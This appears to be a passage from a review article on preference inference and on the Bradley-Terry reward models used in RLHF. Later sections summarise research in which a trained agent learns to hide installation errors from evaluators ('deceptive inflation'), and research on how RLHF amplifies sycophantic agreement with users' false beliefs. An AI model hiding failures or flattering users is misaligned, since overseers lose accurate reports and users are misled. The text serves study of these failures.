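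This objection makes Conjecture 9 look much less secure, but the analogy with physics is limited. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, considers two theories of gravity that make exactly the same predictions. No data could change their relative probability, but in practice this doesn't matter, because either theory can be used to make predictions. Two reward functions can also predict the same behaviour, but a machine acting on one would bring chocolate, while a machine acting on the other would hide it.

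The mirror image is a problem whether or not Conjecture 9 is true. Simplicity priors typically halve the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit in its program. If the two reversals add three bits, the sensible pair starts out only eight times as likely as its opposite, and that ratio stays the same however long the observer watches. A machine that acted on those odds would be taking a big risk.

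### Normative assumptions

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond what they observe and a preference for simple explanations. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, are about which preferences are plausible and what behaviour counts as approximately rational. They compare the problem of inferring preferences from behaviour to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be.

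Evidence about how a person's brain makes decisions might reduce how much an observer has to assume. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, so the better hand will win the money. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, and she calls because his confidence suggests he has the winning cards. These two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call. If an observer could see that Alice's decision procedure estimates the odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, the first explanation would be much more plausible. With a real brain, though, the observer would first have to work out which parts represent the cards and which represent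 Bob.

Even knowing an agent's full decision procedure isn't always enough to show which of its choices were mistakes. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an informal essay, describes an agent whose entire algorithm is to press one button until an outside observer presses a switch, then press a second button until the observer presses the switch again, and so on. One could say that the agent wants to press whichever button the switch indicates, or that it always wants to press the first button and the switch interferes. The same ambiguity arises when someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement.

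### Learning the planner from data

A fairly weak normative assumption might be enough if a machine could learn the rest. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on simulated people who moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of these people planned perfectly, while others were myopic, discounted hyperbolically, or had too much or too little confidence that their moves would go as intended. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise, which made twelve kinds of person in total.

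They represented the planner with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. The network is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change to any of its weights, or to any reward, would change the policy. To reproduce the observed behaviour, an algorithm can therefore adjust the planner while holding the rewards fixed, adjust the rewards while holding the planner fixed, or adjust both at once.

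The researchers assumed that each person plans in the same way on similar grids. A consistently self-defeating person would also fit this assumption, so they tried adding one of two others. In one version, they gave the algorithm the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. It learned how people plan from those, then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. In the other, they gave it no rewards but assumed that people are close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate simulated perfect planners, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the observed behaviour.

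Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward function by how much true reward a perfect planner would collect by following it. These are the averages across all twelve kinds of person:

| Source of the planner | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learned from examples with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Started near optimal, then adjusted | 86.4% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
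| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Adjusted without a near-optimal start | 2.6% |

The bottom row illustrates the impossibility result. Without a normative assumption, the algorithm learned almost nothing useful about what people wanted, yet it was better at predicting their behaviour. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal, and the gap was similar for most of the other simulated people. This supports Christiano's point that accurate prediction is the wrong test of an error model.

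The gain of seven to ten percentage points over the Boltzmann-rational assumption is modest, and Shah and colleagues say the neural network's inexact planning lowers performance by more than that. When they replaced the network with an exact calculation, acting on the rewards inferred from a perfect planner's behaviour collected 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for the planner learned from known rewards. They expect better networks to narrow this gap. However, the exact calculation scored this well only when people's choices contained no random noise. It averaged 71.9% across all twelve kinds of person, and only 8.7% for the unbiased person with Boltzmann noise.

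Real people would be harder to learn from. Nobody can supply 8,000 complete policies, and the researchers acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. Known rewards are also harder to get outside a laboratory. In a laboratory, an experimenter can pay people to pursue a particular goal, but elsewhere someone has to judge what they were trying to achieve.

### How economists handle mistakes

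Economists met the same problem when they tried to measure welfare. Under the traditional theory of revealed preference, people prefer whatever they choose, so no choice can count as a mistake. Behavioural economists had documented too many mistakes to accept this, but they still wanted to measure welfare using people's own choices.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious solution in 2009. They count option A as better than option B if the person never chooses B when both are available. The analyst can first discard choices that independent evidence shows were mistakes. For example, if an American in London looks the wrong way and steps in front of a bus, that choice does not show that they wanted to be hit.

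The hyperbolic discounter is a harder case. This person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but plans to wait the extra day when both payments are a month away. If both choices count, the method ranks neither option above the other. It ranks waiting higher if the analyst discards the choice made under temptation, and taking the money early higher if the analyst discards the one made in advance. The method's rankings don't go beyond what the choices support, but it often gives no ranking until someone decides which choices to leave out.

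Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin preferred to state a theory of mistakes explicitly and use it to infer preferences from behaviour. A gambler who accepts poor odds to bet on tails after a run of heads may wrongly believe that tails is due, or he may enjoy betting on tails after heads. If the analyst assumes that he cares only about money, the analyst can infer the false belief from his bets and work out what he would have chosen without it. This yields more definite conclusions than Bernheim and Rangel's method, but they are only as reliable as the assumption about money.

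### Are preferences the right target?

These methods all assume that people have preferences to infer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that preferences are basic enough to be the target of alignment, even if an observer could infer them.

An observer could partly answer Armstrong and Mindermann by replacing the preference for the simplest explanation with the assumption that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Habits, for instance, save people the effort of planning afresh each time. This assumption, known as resource rationality, counts against the theory that the chocolate buyer tries to avoid chocolate and always fails, because nobody saves effort by reliably doing the opposite of what they want. It is still a normative assumption, though a plausible one, and it doesn't obviously show whether the impatient person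 is saving effort or just cares less about the future.

Their deeper objection is that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that they can't be weighed on a common scale. They give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor consider them equally good, in which case her preferences are incomplete.

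The Boltzmann-rational model can't represent a person who finds two options incomparable. Suppose a woman deciding whether to emigrate chooses to stay half the time, and still stays half the time when emigrating comes with a $1,000 grant. In the model, a 50% choice means that two options have equal value, so staying is worth the same as emigrating with or without the grant. This implies that the grant is worth nothing to her, but she would always rather emigrate with it than without it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove a related result: a person who has to pick between incomparable options will look irrational to a machine, because she may reverse her choice when the same options come up again. The machine would treat the reversal as a mistake, although she never settled which option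 was better.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. Someone might judge two jobs by how honest, interesting and secure they are, weigh these considerations against each other as far as possible, and only then form a preference. A reward function can record that preference without the reasons behind it, which makes it a poor guide to options the person has never considered. Preferences can also change as people learn more or adapt to bad circumstances. When the change doesn't come from better information, it isn't clear whether a machine should serve the old preferences or the new ones.

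Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow norms suited to their role and negotiated by the people affected. A good assistant would still learn what its user prefers, but it wouldn't claim to know whether the user should emigrate, and it might refuse to help the user hurt someone. They accept reward functions for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other.

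One way to defend preferences as the target is to argue that rational people must have complete ones. Suppose the would-be emigrant holds a place abroad with the $1,000 grant. She doesn't prefer it to staying at home, so she might agree to swap. She might then swap staying at home for a place abroad without the grant, which would leave her $1,000 worse off than when she started. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has developed the most extensive arguments of this kind. However, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, she can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up the place with the grant, she would refuse the place without it.

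A better defence allows preferences to be incomplete. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, as in an assistance game. He defines preferences to include everything a person cares about, including other people's welfare, so developers don't have to choose values for everyone else. Benavoli and colleagues work with the same objective, though they say they don't necessarily endorse it, and allow incomplete preferences. This version can accommodate the emigrant's dilemma, but it leaves open what to do when preferences change or when someone wants to harm others.

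Role-based norms handle those cases better, but they don't avoid the problem of mistakes. A machine would have to learn what a good assistant does from what people say and do. People can be wrong about that too, so someone would still have to decide which of their judgements to trust.

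## Does the model hold for the human comparisons that train language models?

Developers use the Bradley-Terry model, the two-option version of the Boltzmann-rational model, to turn human comparisons into a training signal for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an evaluator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the response they judge better. Developers collect many of these choices and train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict them by giving each response a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce responses that score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

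Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. If the evaluator chose y⁺ over y⁻, the training loss is

loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))))].

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the evaluator's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. The formula has no β because developers usually fix it at 1.

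This way of reading comparisons is still common. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) compares seven training methods and classes four as based on the Bradley-Terry model, including the original form of RLHF and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO uses the same loss without a separate reward model. It scores a response by how much more likely the language model is to produce it than before DPO training, on a logarithmic scale. The survey covers published methods, so it doesn't show how much any company's training depends on these methods. Developers can also reward a model for passing automatic checks, such as software tests, which don't require a model of human choice.

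In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain that the loss assumes every response has one true score, and that evaluators depart from it only by random errors like those in McFadden's random utility model. It also assumes that these errors have the same spread for every prompt and favour neither response. If most evaluators overrate long answers, the errors favour the longer response, and the reward model learns to overrate long answers too.

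### When the right ordering is enough

The main defence of the Bradley-Terry model is that training may not need accurate probabilities. Suppose a developer generates 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Doubling or cubing every score would change the predicted probabilities but not the winner. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. Their argument assumes that evaluators are right at least half the time, and more often when the gap in quality is larger. This is weaker than the Bradley-Terry assumption, because the logistic formula is only one of many that satisfy it. The argument is similar to the earlier result that the Boltzmann-rational model recovers the best policy if people take the best action most often.

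Sun and colleagues say that knowing the order of the options is enough when a system selects among sampled responses, or when it makes a single choice in each situation and nothing later depends on it. It isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that either loses 10 or wins a prize. At even odds, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11, and −0.5 if the prize is 9. The agent should therefore gamble in the first case and take the safe option in the second, even though the order of the three outcomes is the same in both.

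Standard RLHF also uses the sizes of the gaps between scores, because it weighs a higher score against the penalty for changing the language model. Widening the gap between two responses' scores makes the language model favour the higher-scoring one more strongly, even though their order hasn't changed.

### Evaluators who disagree

The assumption of one true score per response fails when evaluators want different things. Suppose 75% of evaluators prefer response A, 25% prefer response B, and everyone picks the one they prefer. A wins 75% of the comparisons, so the model fits a score gap of ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1, in favour of A. If A is worth 1 more than B to the majority and 10 less to the minority, A is worse by 1.75 on average. If A is worth only 1 less to the minority, it is better by 0.5 on average. Both populations produce the same comparisons, so no algorithm could distinguish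 them using only that data.

If evaluators' choices were noisy, they would partly reflect how strong each person's preference is. If each evaluator followed the Bradley-Terry formula, people with a preference of 1 for A would choose it 73% of the time, and people with a preference of 10 for B would almost never choose A. A would then win 55% of comparisons, and the fitted gap would shrink to about 0.2 but still favour A, even though A is worse on average.

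*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users a little but harms poorer students a lot.

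They also proved that when all pairs are equally likely to be compared, the reward model ranks responses by Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating the others. Suppose 60% of evaluators rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although most evaluators prefer A. Without C, it would rank A first. The ranking of two responses can thus depend on which other responses the developer included.

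The fitted order matches average benefit if disagreement adds the same kind of independent random variation to every response. That condition fails in the Pell Grant case, where opinions vary far more about one kind of content than about the rest. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving more weight to strong preferences could also be dangerous, because it would favour the people with the most extreme ones.

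Mixed instructions can have the same effect as mixed evaluators. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which half the comparisons are based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of these prompts, while one trained on both halves did so for 25.1%. They then trained a model that gives each response a range of possible scores, and judged responses by the bottom of the range. This cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The range is wide where the two goals conflict, so the method penalises answers that are helpful but harmful.

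More pairwise comparisons may not reveal who disagrees with whom. Raheja and Pochhi report a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices can't identify the different types of evaluator in a mixed group, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. For example, if half the evaluators rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. Every pair also splits 50–50 if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Full rankings would distinguish the two groups, because everyone's second choice is B in the first group and A in the second.

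Sometimes no set of scores fits the pooled comparisons. Suppose a third of the evaluators rank three responses A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match these proportions, the Bradley-Terry model would have to score A ln 2 above B, B ln 2 above C, and C ln 2 above A, which is impossible. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a cycle of this kind to show that a more detailed reward model isn't always better. A more detailed model can give different scores to responses that a crude one has to score the same, so it can capture more of the real differences between them, but it can also expose more cycles that no scores can fit. In tests on three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest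 at an intermediate level of detail. Their result extends to DPO.

### Judging behaviour that takes many steps

Evaluators judge a chatbot's finished response, but for a robot or an agent they may see two short clips of a longer task. The usual approach applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the sum of rewards within each clip, which ignores the situation at the end of each clip. A clip of a car speeding towards a wall contains no penalty yet, while a clip of a car that has just swerved away with a scrape contains a small one, so the first clip has the higher sum.

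Knox and colleagues propose that people judge such clips by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. If chance plays no part in the task,

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the most total reward obtainable from that point on. The speeding car has high regret because it has moved to a far worse position. The model keeps the exponential formula and replaces each clip's sum of rewards with its regret, multiplied by −1.

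They tested both versions with 50 people, who learned the rules and rewards of a delivery game and then made 1,812 comparisons. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 57%, against 54% for summed reward. The difference is small, and both models left much of people's behaviour unexplained, but reward functions learned with the regret model also tended to produce better policies.

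Comparisons based on summed reward can also fail to distinguish rewards that call for different behaviour. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal. If 2 were added to every step's reward, the agent would score highest by wandering forever. People who judged clips of equal length by summed reward would make the same comparisons before and after the change, because it adds the same amount to each clip. People who judged by regret would make different comparisons, because different actions would now be best. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a different error, in which a developer reads regret-based judgements as summed reward. The learned score then measures how an action compares with the best one available, but the developer treats it as a reward.

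Another option is to train people to make comparisons the way the model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people to calculate either regret or summed reward and judge by it. With ten people in each group, both kinds of training made the comparisons fit the intended model significantly better. But a better fit didn't always produce a better reward function. Regret training led to near-optimal policies more often, while summed-reward training gave comparatively poor results. Only the summed-reward training carried over when people learned the method in one game and applied it in another. The researchers suspect that learning to use regret and then learning a new game was too tiring.

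The experimenters had also taught these participants the true rewards, whereas evaluators of a language model are given no rewards to calculate from. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that modeling preferences by regret rather than summed reward makes little difference when a language model gives a single response, but they expect the choice to matter more in training for longer tasks.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

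Longer tasks also make it harder for evaluators to see what the system did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) assume that evaluators are Boltzmann-rational about what they believe happened. An evaluator compares two logs, forms a belief about the events behind each, and tends to choose the log with the higher expected value under that belief. A reward model trained on these choices then learns how good the system's behaviour looks to evaluators rather than how good it is.

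In one of their examples, an agent has installed a graphics driver and can try to install a second program, CUDA. It can also suppress error messages, so that a failed attempt leaves the same log as no attempt. Here, the evaluator assigns an extra penalty of 5 to a hidden error. The last two columns show how each outcome looks to an evaluator who sees a 20% or an 80% chance of a hidden failure when the log mentions only the driver.

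| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Looks like (20% suspicion) | Looks like (80% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Both successes | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | Driver success and an error | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Driver success only | −9 | −1 | −7 |
| No attempt | Driver success only | 1 | −1 | −7 |

Suppose installation works half the time. Trying with errors shown is worth 3.5 on average, which is the best the agent can do. Trying with errors hidden is worth only 1, but it looks like 5 to the evaluator with 20% suspicion, so RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors. If hiding errors carries a penalty of h, a hidden failure looks better than a visible one whenever the evaluator's suspicion is below 5/(5 + h).

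Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The learned policy looks better to the evaluator than the truly best policy does, and the evaluator overestimates its results by more on average. The agent need not intend to deceive, and the evaluator makes no systematic error in choosing between logs.

A more suspicious evaluator prevents the hiding but can cause a different problem. Suppose installation works only 20% of the time. Stopping after the driver is then best, with a value of 1, while trying the installation with errors shown is worth −1. But an evaluator with 80% suspicion takes the short log as a likely cover-up and values it at −7. The agent therefore learns to try the installation just to show that it is hiding nothing. This is called overjustification. The evaluator underestimates the agent's policy less than it would the best policy, but the agent's policy achieves less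 true reward. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

They proved that these two problems cover every failure of this kind, provided the log is determined entirely by what happened. If the truly best policy isn't among those that look best, any policy that does look best must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The same result holds for DPO.

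A developer who knew exactly what the evaluator believed could only partly correct for it. In the example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. If the evaluator thinks both are equally likely, the comparisons reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. The true values are both 11, but values of 1 for success with errors shown and 21 for success with errors hidden would produce the same feedback, and an agent trained on those values would hide errors again.

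This ambiguity doesn't always arise. In four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed, accounting for the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. In practice, beliefs differ between people, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complicated computer system. Letting evaluators ask the system what it did could help, if they could rely on the answers.

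### Comparisons that favour the wrong answer

Evaluators can also prefer the worse response even when nothing is hidden from them. For example, they may favor sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with a user's stated belief even when it is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces how a preference for agreement passes from the comparisons to the reward model and then grows in training.

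Suppose a language model agrees with a user's false belief half the time before RLHF, and the reward model scores every agreeing response 1 point higher than every correction. In the idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(s × score), where s is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Agreement rises to 73% at s = 1 and 95% at s = 3, so a moderate bias in the scores can make the model agree almost every time.

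Shapira and colleagues consider pairs of responses in which one agrees with the user and the other corrects them. They take the logarithm of the odds that evaluators prefer the agreeing response, and average it over all such pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the data, the scores favour agreement on average exactly when this average log-odds is positive, in which case weak training increases sycophancy.

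Strong training can increase agreement even when the average score favours correction. Suppose a model gives one correction half the time and ten equally likely agreeing responses the other half. Evaluators prefer nine of the agreeing responses to the correction 60% of the time, but prefer the correction to the tenth 99% of the time. The average log-odds of preferring agreement are slightly negative, so the average score favours correction. But at s = 1 agreement rises from 50% to 57%, because training nearly eliminates the tenth response and makes the other nine more likely.

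To see how common the problem is, the team added false beliefs to factual questions. For each resulting prompt, they used public reward models to score 64 responses that agreed with the false belief and 64 that corrected it. Agreement had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a language model generate several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they generated more responses, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher on average and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts.

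The proposed remedy penalizes responses that agree with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making sycophancy worse, but they haven't tested it in a full training run. The remedy requires a reliable way to detect agreement and knowledge of which beliefs are false.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) adjusts β instead. A second language model estimates the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the evaluator's choice, and training uses a lower β for suspect comparisons, so they affect the scores less. One bias the paper targets appears in a puzzle about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about discrimination. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is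 a bank teller.

They tested the method on a set of about 29,000 problems covering many biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer 3 to 1. A language model trained with a fixed β gave the correct answer about 1.8% of the time, down from 42.4% before training. With β adjusted for each comparison, it was correct 67.6% of the time. As with the impatient person, no fixed positive β could have corrected the error, because with labels at 3 to 1, training favours the correct answer only if the β for biased choices is less than a third of the β for the others.

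The improvement depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 types of bias that it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four that it recognised little better than chance, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where its judgements consistently went in the wrong direction.

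Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism. Their test problems each had an answer designated as the least biased, which for the Linda problem follows from probability theory. The method therefore needs a normative assumption about which choices are mistakes, and that assumption is harder to justify when someone simply prefers a smaller reward today to a larger one later.
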